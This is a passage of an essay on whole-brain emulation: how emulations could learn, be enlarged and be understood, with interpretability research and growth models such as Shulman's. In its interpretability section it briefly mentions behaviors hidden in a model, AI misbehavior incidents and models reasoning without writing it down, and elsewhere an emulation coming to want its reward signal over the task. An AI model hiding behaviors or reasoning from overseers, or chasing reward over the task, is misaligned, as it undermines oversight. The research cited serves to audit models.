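Time limits how much an emulation can learn this way. Llama 3's training text is roughly 11 trillion words. An emulation that read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 125,000 subjective years to read it all, or 125 calendar years at 1,000 times human speed. AI developers avoid this delay by dividing the text among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates corrections to the network from its own share, and the program averages them after every step.

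A thousand copies of an emulation could each read a different library, but nobody knows how to combine what they learned in a single emulation. Averaging their synaptic strengths would reduce a memory that only one copy had formed to a thousandth of its strength. Adding all the changes together would preserve its strength, but the changes might interfere with one another.

Emulations would need far less text than language models, because people learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text those models are trained on. They would also keep learning as they worked. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which AI models struggled to learn from experience. An emulation of a good player would improve from game to game. But people already learn this way, and a lifetime of study has never taken anyone beyond the human range. Longer study might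 make an emulation extraordinarily knowledgeable without making it reason much better than the best human experts.

Reinforcement learning might transfer to emulations more easily. An owner could trigger an emulation's reward signals whenever a computer verified its proof, and the brain's update rules would then modify the brain. At ten minutes a problem, an emulation working 16 hours a day would work through about a hundred problems daily. A million problems would take 27 subjective years, or ten days of real time at 1,000 times human speed.

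Practice usually makes people better at the thing they practice and not much else. Retraining an emulation by giving it a reward signal for each correct proof would also resemble giving someone a drug for every right answer. Too much dopamine activity can contribute to psychosis, and the emulation might come to want the signal more than the proof, which would be a severe case of value drift.

### Raising an emulated infant

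To repeat the whole training process, an owner would have to raise an emulated infant. The builders would scan the brain of a baby who had died and then simulate its growth. A newborn has most of its cortical neurons but only a fraction of the synapses it will have later, so the model would need rules for how fibers find their targets and how synapses form and disappear, in addition to the update rules an adult emulation needs. An error too small to notice in an afternoon could build up over twenty years of simulated growth. If the child grew up with poor judgment, its owner might not be able to tell whether the simulation or the upbringing had caused it.

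The computing might be affordable. At $40 per subjective hour, twenty subjective years would cost about $7 million. Those years would take about a week at 1,000 times human speed, or four years at five times human speed. The child would also need parents, teachers and friends who ran as fast as it did.

Childhood may be hard to shorten. Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* describes a biological pattern in which brains start out flexible but inefficient, then become efficient but less flexible. Young chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by age seven, while human children in foraging societies don't until about fifteen. If the most intelligent species need the longest childhoods, a mind with more to learn might need an even longer one.

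AI developers can test most ideas first on small networks, and may learn within hours whether a change is promising from a network with a thousandth of the final number of parameters. An emulated child with a thousandth of a human brain wouldn't learn algebra at all, so the owner couldn't use one to test ways of improving algebra. The owner could test changes to simpler abilities on emulated animals, but some changes would need a full human childhood to test, and every failed change would leave a child damaged.

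An emulated infant raised in the ordinary way becomes an ordinary person, without the skills of the engineer the firm had been copying. To get a better mind, the owner would have to change how the child develops, most obviously by giving it more neurons.

### Adding neurons to an adult

Engineers can enlarge an artificial network without retraining it from scratch. They replace one unit with two identical ones, give both the same inputs and halve the strength of their outgoing connections, so the larger network produces the same outputs as the original. Further training can then give the two units different functions, provided they start out slightly different.

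An owner could duplicate an emulation's neurons in the same way. At first the emulation would feel and behave exactly as before, and be no cleverer. Twin neurons that received the same signals and followed the same update rules would stay identical indefinitely, so the owner would have to add small random differences. Any improvement would then have to come from the emulation's later experience.

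Alternatively, the owner could add a new patch of cortex. Its neurons would have the usual connections to one another, and simulated fibers would join it to existing areas. In a skull, a larger cortex needs longer fibers, which take up space and delay signals, but in a simulation the owner could make the delays as short as they wanted.

Experiments on living animals show that brains can incorporate new neurons without anyone working out the local circuit. *Neuronal Replacement in Stem Cell Therapy for Stroke* reviews work in which neurons grafted into intact brains sent fibers to the same places as host neurons of the same type, and other grafted cells responded to sensory input much as host neurons did. *Pluripotent Stem Cells for Brain Repair* describes an experiment in which Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues put lab-grown neurons into the damaged visual cortex of adult mice. Three to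 nine months later, half of the grafted neurons they recorded fired more after a flash of light.

Grafted brain tissue takes time to become active. In *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue*, new tissue in mouse visual cortex was nearly silent after two weeks and steadily active after five, and by the ninth week its pattern of electrical activity was similar to that of normal cortex. Grafts can also influence behavior. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* reports that human tissue transplanted into newborn rats joined their sensory circuits, and that activating it with light could make the rats seek a reward.

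This research aims to repair brains or study disease, so it provides little evidence about making healthy animals smarter. Even repair is a long way off. The US health research agency ARPA-H, in *FRONT program selects performer team*, announced a five-year effort to regrow damaged neocortex, and its program manager said that no current technology can regrow this tissue and restore lost function. Young neurons in a living graft also grow toward chemical signals and find their own targets, whereas the owner of a basic emulation would have to simulate that growth or choose the connections.

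Even a well-connected patch of new cortex would start out untrained. Its neurons would have to learn useful patterns in their input, and the rest of the brain would have to learn to use their output. Mice take a few months to use new cortex to respond to flashes, but an emulation might take years to use it for mathematics. The owner could speed this up by making old synapses more changeable, at the risk of erasing what they stored.

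The patch could also do harm or have no effect. About four in five cortical neurons excite their targets and the rest inhibit them, so adding the wrong mix could cause seizures. If the patch produced only noise at first, the old circuits might learn to ignore it. Other parts of the brain might also limit what the extra cortex could achieve. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* notes that species with more neurons in the cortex also have more in the cerebellum. Enlarging only the cortex would produce a brain with proportions that had never evolved. Duplicating neurons throughout the brain would avoid some of these problems, but the result would take more computing power to run.

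### What a larger brain gains

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Different ways of analyzing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective publication had probably inflated the result somewhat.

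Genetic studies suggest that part of the link between brain size and intelligence is causal. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that the link also appears within families, where the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. In one study of DNA variants, the 24 most strongly linked to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction, but only 62 percent of the 243 most strongly linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. One would expect this if brain size were one of many causes of intelligence. The pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants, and Lee and Morris suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

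The correlation between brain volume and IQ gives a rough estimate of how much enlargement might help. The standard deviation of brain volume is about a tenth of the average, so if the whole correlation were causal, enlarging a brain by 10 percent would add 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 IQ points. Doubling a brain takes about seven increases of 10 percent and would add 26 points, or 11 to 40 using the lowest and highest correlations. The tenfold enlargement that Byrnes imagined would add 87 points if it applied to the whole brain.

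These figures extend a trend far beyond the people it describes, and the trend doesn't hold even for every group of people. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size, although their average intelligence differs very little or not at all. Other features of the brain probably compensate. But if the number of neurons matters and brain volume is a poor measure of it, adding neurons could raise intelligence more than the calculation suggests. According to *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, nobody appears to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

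Comparisons among animals suggest that neuron count predicts ability better than brain volume does. A giraffe's cortex weighs more than five times as much as a rhesus monkey's, but *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* gives both animals about 1.7 billion cortical neurons. A gorilla's cortex weighs about as much as the giraffe's and has an estimated 8.9 billion. Humans have about 15 billion, according to *Neurons And Intelligence*, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that human brains follow the same scaling rules as those of other primates. But species differ in many other ways, so extra neurons may not be all that separates humans from other apes, and *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes neuron counts as "noisy" predictors of what animals can do.

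Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees must come from better algorithms. Our brains are about four times as large as theirs, but evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If quadrupling an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. He adds that a brain 25 percent larger than average doesn't automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large and aren't superintelligent.

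Yudkowsky thinks that larger brains benefited our ancestors. Suppose a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra neurons had added little thinking, or extra thinking had been nearly useless, selection would have favored a smaller brain that did the same work. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra neurons must have added substantial thinking, and that thinking must have been substantially useful. This is a good argument against the view that greater intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware. But brains were growing while their algorithms improved, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that we can learn very little from this history about the return from enlarging a brain whose algorithms stay the same. An owner who couldn't improve an emulation's algorithms would have only that return to rely on.

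Breeding and genetic experiments come closer to measuring the effect of enlarging a brain. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) compared guppies from lines bred for large and small brains. After five generations, the large-brained females had 15.4 percent more brain mass and 11.9 percent more neurons. Large-brained fish from these lines had previously done better than small-brained ones on several tests, including learning mazes and numbers. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size made no difference to how later generations approached a task in which the rewarded choice was repeatedly switched.

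*Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* (Max Planck Society, 2021) describes mice that grew extra cortical neurons after researchers gave them a gene found only in humans. The mice made fewer mistakes when learning how a water bottle's position changed each day. They were also less anxious, so the extra neurons, or the gene itself, had changed their temperament. One person who had read widely about such experiments described other engineered mice that became unusually aggressive and antisocial.

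In both kinds of experiment, the animals grew up using their extra neurons, so the results support enlarging an infant brain more than an adult one. They also show that a change can help even if no one knows why, although the gains so far are small and limited to simple tasks.

Emulated mice could be a much better test. An experimenter could double the size of a simulated newborn mouse's cortex, raise the mouse beside an unaltered copy, and then try four times the normal size. If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its number of neurons, eight weeks of mouse life, not counting the extra neurons, would cost about $44,000 at today's price of $40,000 an hour for a human emulation, or about $44 when that price is $40 an hour. If doubling kept helping in mice and then in monkeys, an owner would have good reason to try it in an emulated human infant, even if nobody could explain how the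 extra neurons helped.

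## Emulations studying their own brains

Emulations would be opaque until someone explained how they work. The fourth premise of the opacity argument is that this would take a long time, even with emulations doing the research. Emulations would have far better access to a brain than any neuroscientist has had, so the premise depends on how much of our current ignorance about the brain comes from poor access.

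### What an emulated neuroscientist could do

Suppose an emulated neuroscientist wants to know how people solve equations. They make a copy of themselves, give it an equation, and record every spike in its brain for the ten seconds it takes to answer. At two spikes per neuron per second and eight bytes per spike, the recording takes up about 14 terabytes, which fits on one or two disk drives. Then the neuroscientist restores the copy to the moment before it saw the equation and runs it again.

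A living person never solves the same problem twice in the same state, because the first attempt changes the brain. An emulation restarted from the same saved state would do the same thing each time, provided the simulator also reused the same random numbers. If the experimenter then changed one thing and the answer differed, that change must have caused the difference.

On the next run the experimenter could silence a small patch of cortex, then restore it and silence another. At $40 an hour, silencing 10,000 patches for a minute each would cost about $6,700. Silencing each of the brain's 86 billion neurons for a minute would cost about $57 billion, so even a rich laboratory would have to choose which neurons to test. The experimenter could also teach algebra to a thousand copies in different ways and compare their synapses one by one, since all the copies started with the same brain.

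These experiments would reveal how the emulation works, which may differ from how the original brain worked if the builders left something out. That difference hardly matters to someone who wants to improve the emulation. Slow processes are a bigger problem, because nobody can see what six months of learning does to a brain without running it for six subjective months.

### How much understanding a redesign needs

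Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected new molecular tools to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from getting data to interpreting it. Emulation would nearly complete that shift, but interpretation might still be hard. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, point out that simulating a network alone often doesn't explain why it behaves realistically. They used a simplified mathematical description of their network to find the reasons.

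To redesign a part of an emulation, somebody would need to know roughly four things about it:

1. how its output depends on its input, accurately enough to build a synthetic replacement that works as well;
2. what problem it solves and by what steps;
3. which other parts use its output, and what they need from it;
4. what limits its performance.

Replacing a circuit isn't enough to improve it, because an engineer could train an artificial network to imitate the circuit and end up with a second opaque object that works no better. A designer who knows the steps the circuit carries out can try to improve them. Knowing which other parts of the brain use its output helps the designer avoid breaking those parts, a problem that also makes tangled code hard to edit. It also helps to know what limits the emulation's performance, since a larger memory would be wasted if the limit was attention.

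Emulations' knowledge of their own brains is useful in practice if it predicts the effects of changes that nobody has tried. Even imperfect predictions help. If one untested change in a thousand is an improvement, a theory that raises the success rate to one in twenty cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of fifty. Improving one part of the brain also doesn't require understanding the whole.

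### Explaining a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a test of what complete access to a system can achieve. Jonas and Kording studied the chip from an early Atari console as if it were a brain. Engineers had already photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, recorded every transistor, and analyzed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods. They could check their results against how the chip actually works, because people designed it.

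| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | several apparent types | the chip has only one physical type |
| Disable each transistor in turn | 186 transistors that stopped only one of the three games | they do general jobs, such as addition |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors with a strong preference | the ones they examined had no direct link to brightness |
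| Estimate which regions influence which | some real influences, but one missed in Pitfall | the missed one, from the accumulator to the registers, is obvious |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | patterns that matched the clock and the read-write signal | both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

None of this came close to what an engineering student learns, that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, changes what is stored in its registers, and repeats. If neuroscientists with perfect data couldn't work this out for a processor with 3,510 transistors, perfect data on 86 billion neurons would not by itself explain a brain.

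But the study tests only a particular set of methods, and Jonas and Kording describe their own use of them as naive. They watched the games start up and never gave the chip a task of their own choosing. They suggest they would have learned much more from switching off transistors if they had also controlled the program, for instance by making the chip do the same sum repeatedly. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, since they could have looked for one. An emulated neuroscientist could choose the copy's tasks, but with less control, because a person doing sums is also seeing and breathing, and may be bored. The study also provides little evidence about how long the job would take people who invented new methods as they went along, which emulations would have time to do.

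Jonas and Kording are less sure about the brain itself. They argue that guessing a model and improving it by testing can work if the brain is simple, but "may not ever converge" if it isn't.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

Research on fruit flies is more encouraging, partly because the researchers began with a good idea of what the circuit does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The researchers knew from the connectome which neurons connect and roughly how strongly. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They set these by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity from flies.

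They trained 50 models and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types of neuron whose preference biologists had measured. They also identified the two families of neurons that first detect the direction of movement. Models with the right wiring but random settings did badly on direction, as did trained models built using only which types of neuron connect to which.

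An emulation's owner can already read the activity of every neuron, so predicting it would be of little use. But the trained models also provided clues to how the circuit works, which matters more. A motion-detecting neuron gets fast excitation from the middle of its field of view and delayed inhibition from one side, and the timing of the two differs with the direction of movement. Someone who knew this could presumably make the neuron prefer slower movement by lengthening the delay. Redesigning a brain requires this kind of understanding, although this example covers only one small job in the eye of a fly.

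Good performance didn't guarantee the right explanation. In some of the 50 models, one type of neuron preferred downward motion, but in real flies it prefers upward motion. These models' average error on the task was less than half a percent higher than that of the models that got the direction right. Lappalainen and colleagues found that measuring this one type of neuron was enough to rule out the wrong models, and also showed what two of its neighbors do. In an emulation, that measurement would take almost no effort.

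Philip Shiu's team, whose model predicted feeding and grooming responses well, also switched simulated neurons on and off to find out which ones drive a movement. Other researchers have looked for explanations directly in the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes, probably by responding to the orientation of edges. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some hope that brains can be divided into manageable parts. In its mathematical model of the fly's wiring, activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Other analyses of the same brain found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that such groups may be less independent. Researchers would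 need experiments on living flies to settle this for real brains, but tests on an emulated fly could settle it for the emulation in an afternoon.

Motion detection and feeding are easy cases for this approach. Lappalainen's team could define a score for motion detection and train the model to improve it. But nobody can yet list the separate tasks involved in having a good idea for a proof, and identifying them may be the hardest part of explaining human intelligence.

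### Reading artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are the closest thing we have to a mind open to full inspection. Their owners can see every parameter and signal, repeat any calculation exactly, and remove any part and put it back. Yet Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that researchers understand a network's mathematics exactly but not why it leads to the behavior they see.

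Early results in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, were discouraging. In a language model that OpenAI examined in 2023, only about 1.7 percent of neurons made sense by the company's most generous measure. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. To separate the concepts, they trained a second network to translate the first into cleaner components.

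Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these signals have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of one another. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The neuron that responded to both the cat and the car was detecting a V shape found in both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

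Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak signals to include. Later work supports the main idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's workings can be described with as few plain neurons as translated components.

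A stricter test of a description is what it allows someone to do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents experimented on the neurons of another Qwen model and described each one in words. A second model that read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong signals from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is close to building a replacement for the neuron, at least for one neuron at a time.

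Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a network. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. A neuron's description is like a dictionary entry. A person could learn every word of German from a dictionary and still be unable to say why one German proof is more elegant than another. Similarly, nobody can yet trace how a large model's millions of neurons combine to produce a good proof.

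Larger emulations may be harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 models need on each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If brains behave similarly, enlarging an emulation would increase the number of neurons that need explaining.

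Some explanations will also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which can't do anything. The more of a brain someone can measure, the more false findings they risk. Someone who tested all 86 billion neurons of an emulation for a link with algebra, and accepted a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive each time, would find about 4.3 billion links even if none existed. Rerunning the emulation exactly would make these results easy to check, but somebody would have to think of the right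 comparison.

### Whether reading a network has made it more capable

So far, people have used explanations of artificial networks mostly to monitor and correct them rather than to make them smarter, which is the use that would tell us most about the opacity argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap identified neurons that detect harmful text, though usually less well than detectors trained for the purpose, and used other neurons to steer a model's behavior. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model, partly by comparing its neurons with those of the original version. An emulation's owner could similarly look for value drift by comparing an altered copy with the copy it came from.

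Goodfire came closer to an improvement in February 2026 with a training method that bases rewards on a model's internal signals. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with two Goodfire researchers, describes the result as a proof of concept for reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Reducing hallucinations makes a model more reliable and useful, but not necessarily better at hard problems.

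In at least one clearer case, explaining how a network works helped people design a better one. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found that language models contain a mechanism that detects when a word has appeared before and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a new type of network layer partly around this ability, and a small model that combined it with two standard layers predicted text better than a standard model of similar size. But they used the explanation to change the design and then trained a new network from scratch, which the owner of an adult emulation can't do.

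AI companies have had little need to improve neural networks by studying their internals, because training larger ones has worked so well. The shortage of examples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that opacity would slow emulations' self-improvement. An emulation's owner can't rerun its training, so they would have more reason to study its internals.

The companies' priorities have also changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main goal of Anthropic's team was long to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but that it now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of misbehavior and the worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing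 down their reasoning. These changes don't prove that a full explanation is out of reach, but they suggest that groups with complete access may put it off because partial knowledge is useful sooner. A firm that owned emulations would have the same incentive.

### How a learning brain differs

An emulation would be harder to understand than a language model for three reasons. First, a brain keeps learning, so a neuron's role may change within days, whereas a description of a language model's neuron stays true once training has ended. Experimenters could keep returning to the same saved state of the emulation, but they would then learn nothing about how it learns. Second, signals in a brain circulate in loops and the exact timing of a spike may matter, whereas a language model passes signals through its layers in a fixed order for each piece of text. Third, a brain has hundreds of types of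 neuron and many chemical signals, while the units in a language model's layers all follow the same simple formula.

Researchers would also need an enormous variety of experiences to learn what each neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues compared their results with a collection of 10 billion tokens (pieces of words), or about 7.5 billion words. An emulation reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 86 subjective years to read that much. Ten thousand copies could split the reading and finish in about three subjective days, at a cost of some $20 million at $40 an hour. This works because the experimenter only has to pool the recordings, not merge what the copies have learned.

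A brain might be easier to understand in some ways. An emulation can explain what it was trying to do, though people are often wrong about their own thinking. Each neuron also connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. In simulations by Lappalainen and colleagues, sparse wiring made it much easier to infer what the neurons do. When they knew only which neurons were connected, their predictions correlated 0.85 with the truth if a tenth of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 if four-fifths did.

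### Can human minds explain human minds?

Emulated scientists would have human abilities and would be trying to explain those same abilities. According to a saying often credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

This would be a barrier only if one person had to hold the whole explanation in their head. Nobody does that with a modern processor, which has tens of billions of transistors. One engineer knows how its memory works, another knows how to lay out the wiring, and each needs only a short description of the other's part. Written records, computers and the division of labor let a community understand things that no member could understand alone. Byrnes guesses that the brain has at most hundreds or low thousands of kinds of circuit, few enough that a research community could assign a team to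 each.

Self-study isn't logically impossible either. A computer program can print its own code, and programmers routinely use a compiler to build the compiler's next version. The theorems that limit what a system can prove or predict about itself concern what it can do in every possible case, and improving a memory circuit doesn't require that. Emulated scientists could begin with whatever part of their brains they understood first. If improving it made them slightly better at research, the rest of the work would become slightly easier.

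The work could still be slow. A thousand kinds of circuit can interact in 499,500 pairs, and a team that knows one circuit well may not notice that its results matter to another. Some ideas may have to come together in one mind, as when a scientist sees that two puzzles have the same solution. If the knowledge is spread over a million papers, it may be a long time before the right person reads the right two. Copying makes this worse in one respect, because a thousand copies of one brilliant neuroscientist have the same training and habits of thought and are likely to overlook the same things. A project would need many different people as well as many copies.

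Understanding a design isn't always enough to improve on it. Physiologists have long known how the heart pumps blood, yet engineers have struggled to build an artificial heart that works as well and lasts as long.

Emulated scientists wouldn't have to rely on human ability alone. AI agents already do much of the work of describing artificial neurons, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues, and could do the same for those in emulated brains. Enough of this help would remove the circularity, though by then de novo AI might matter more than emulations.

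### Benson-Tilsen's assessment

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, compares emulation with other ways of producing exceptional minds. Benson-Tilsen wants many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average, because he believes nobody alive can work out how to build advanced AI safely. He lists much the same advantages of emulation as those above, including access to all of a brain's internals, "even if they are obscured", and the freedom to test one version against another.

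He nevertheless considers it harder, more speculative and riskier than methods that start from a living brain. He writes that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but understand almost nothing about the processes that take more than five seconds, which thinking also needs. Testing whether a whole emulation works would be extremely expensive, and nobody would have a good standard for testing its parts. He also expects more value drift than with any of his other methods, because the structures beneath the cortex, which have the most to do with what people value, are also the most varied and so the hardest to model. Builders who filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work might produce a mind that reasons well but cares about the wrong things.

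Most of these objections concern making an emulation, and would be much weaker once a faithful one existed. By then its builders would have learned about the slow processes, and could compare any altered part with a working original. Value drift would still be a danger, because understanding the cortex first would let owners improve an emulation's reasoning before anyone could check how the changes affected its motives.

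His preferred method is to make babies from cells whose genomes contain many variants linked to high intelligence. He thinks this could work because it copies what evolution has already produced, whereas emulation requires people to figure out what makes a brain smarter. Geneticists can score a genome without knowing what most of its variants do, and emulations might allow a similar shortcut. Researchers who had scanned many people could look for brain features associated with unusual talent and strengthen them in a copy without understanding how they work. But they would need a great many scans. Genetic studies of intelligence had to include hundreds of thousands of people because each variant has such a small effect.

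## Estimating how long the difficulty would last

Suppose emulated scientists need 200 subjective years of research to understand the brain well enough to redesign it. That would take about ten weeks of calendar time if they run at 1,000 times human speed, but 40 years if they run at five times human speed. Any estimate of how long emulations would stay near human level therefore depends heavily on how fast they run.

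### Subjective years and calendar years

To convert subjective time to calendar time, divide it by the emulation's speed.

| Research needed, in subjective years | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 years | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| 200 | 40 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 2,000 | 400 years | 20 years | 2 years |

Two hundred years is only a round number, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Santiago Ramón y Cajal found evidence that the brain consists of separate cells in the late 1880s, and nearly 140 years later nobody can explain how those cells do algebra. But neuroscientists spent most of that time with far worse tools than emulations would have.

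The years in the table are sequential, and extra copies can't fully replace them. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) doubts that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 people could achieve in ten. Some research has to wait for an experiment to finish, and having ten times as many people look for rare insights doesn't produce them ten times as often.

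Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, and the era they dominate to last "a year or two". He gets that length by extrapolating from the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Each had faster growth than the one before, but a similar total number of people lived in each. If the pattern continues, an era in which the economy doubles in less than a month will be over very quickly. Three past eras are a weak basis for a forecast. If Hanson is right, though, emulations would live through one or two thousand subjective years in which nobody could do more than tweak their minds. He expects each emulation to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, so several generations of researchers might work on the problem and retire in that time.

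Early emulations would probably be much slower than this, since current hardware might manage only about five times human speed. Running at 5 times human speed instead of 1,000 would make the estimate 200 times longer, which may be a larger effect than that of any disagreement about how tangled the brain is. Speeds would presumably rise as engineers designed chips specifically for emulation and packed them closer together. If speed started at five times human and doubled every two calendar years, emulated scientists would complete 200 subjective years of work in just under eight years, with more than half of it done in the last two. If speed doubled every five years, the same work would take about thirteen and a half years.

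Some brain research would stay slow even if the researchers ran faster. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, which would feel like 80 to 250 years to a scientist running at 1,000 times human speed. Fast emulations would therefore do nearly all their experiments on other emulations, and could check their results against living tissue only very slowly.

### Shulman's growth model

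These conversions treat the scientists' speed and numbers as given. But emulated engineers could also work on emulation itself, making it cheaper to run and so adding to their own workforce. In 2008 Shulman proposed a model of this process in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. It begins when a project can run an emulated engineer for less than it would cost to hire a human one. From then on, the project needs computers more than it needs recruits. The model has three quantities:

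- s is the research done so far on improving emulations, in researcher-years;
- h is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which stays fixed in the short run;
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on s.

Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify how e depends on s. A simple assumption is e = k × s^b, where k is a constant and b measures how well research pays off. Each time the total amount of research doubles, efficiency doubles b times. It also helps to define T as the time the first emulated workforce would take to repeat all the research done before it. If a project has used 30,000 researcher-years and can now run 30,000 emulated researchers at human speed, T is one year. Writing s₀ for the research done at the start, the solutions are:

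- if b is below 1, s = s₀ × [1 + (1 − b)t/T]^(1/(1 − b)), so research keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last;
- if b equals 1, s = s₀ × e^(t/T), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718, so research doubles every 0.69 T;
- if b is above 1, s = s₀ × [1 − (b − 1)t/T]^(−1/(b − 1)), so each doubling is quicker than the last and s becomes infinite at t = T/(b − 1).

No real quantity can become infinite, so in the last case the model must fail before that date. It may still describe a period of very fast growth quite well. The table shows how long the improvements would take if T is one year.

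| b | Emulations 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper, with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 2,000 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 9 weeks |

Shulman claimed that steady doubling needs a very specific e(s), and a different one for each amount of hardware. With ten times as much hardware, he wrote, "you get an immediate explosion of improvement in software". The equations don't support this claim as stated. If we measure time in units of hardware multiplied by years, h disappears from the model, so a project with ten times the hardware goes through the same history ten times as fast. When b is 0.5, the extra hardware shortens the wait but still leaves it hopelessly long. When b is 1, growth is a steady doubling whatever the value of h.

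There are two ways to defend part of the claim. Shulman may have meant doubling at one particular rate, such as once a year. Ten times the hardware would then shorten the doubling time to five weeks, which most people would call an explosion. The other way is to include human researchers, whom the equation leaves out. Suppose 3,000 people work beside 300 emulations. Making emulation 10 percent more efficient adds only 30 researchers to a team of 3,300. With ten times the hardware, the emulations make up half the team, and each gain in efficiency noticeably speeds up the search for the next one. Shulman's summary of the post describes something like this. In this version, hardware determines when the feedback becomes important, but b still determines whether progress then accelerates or fades.

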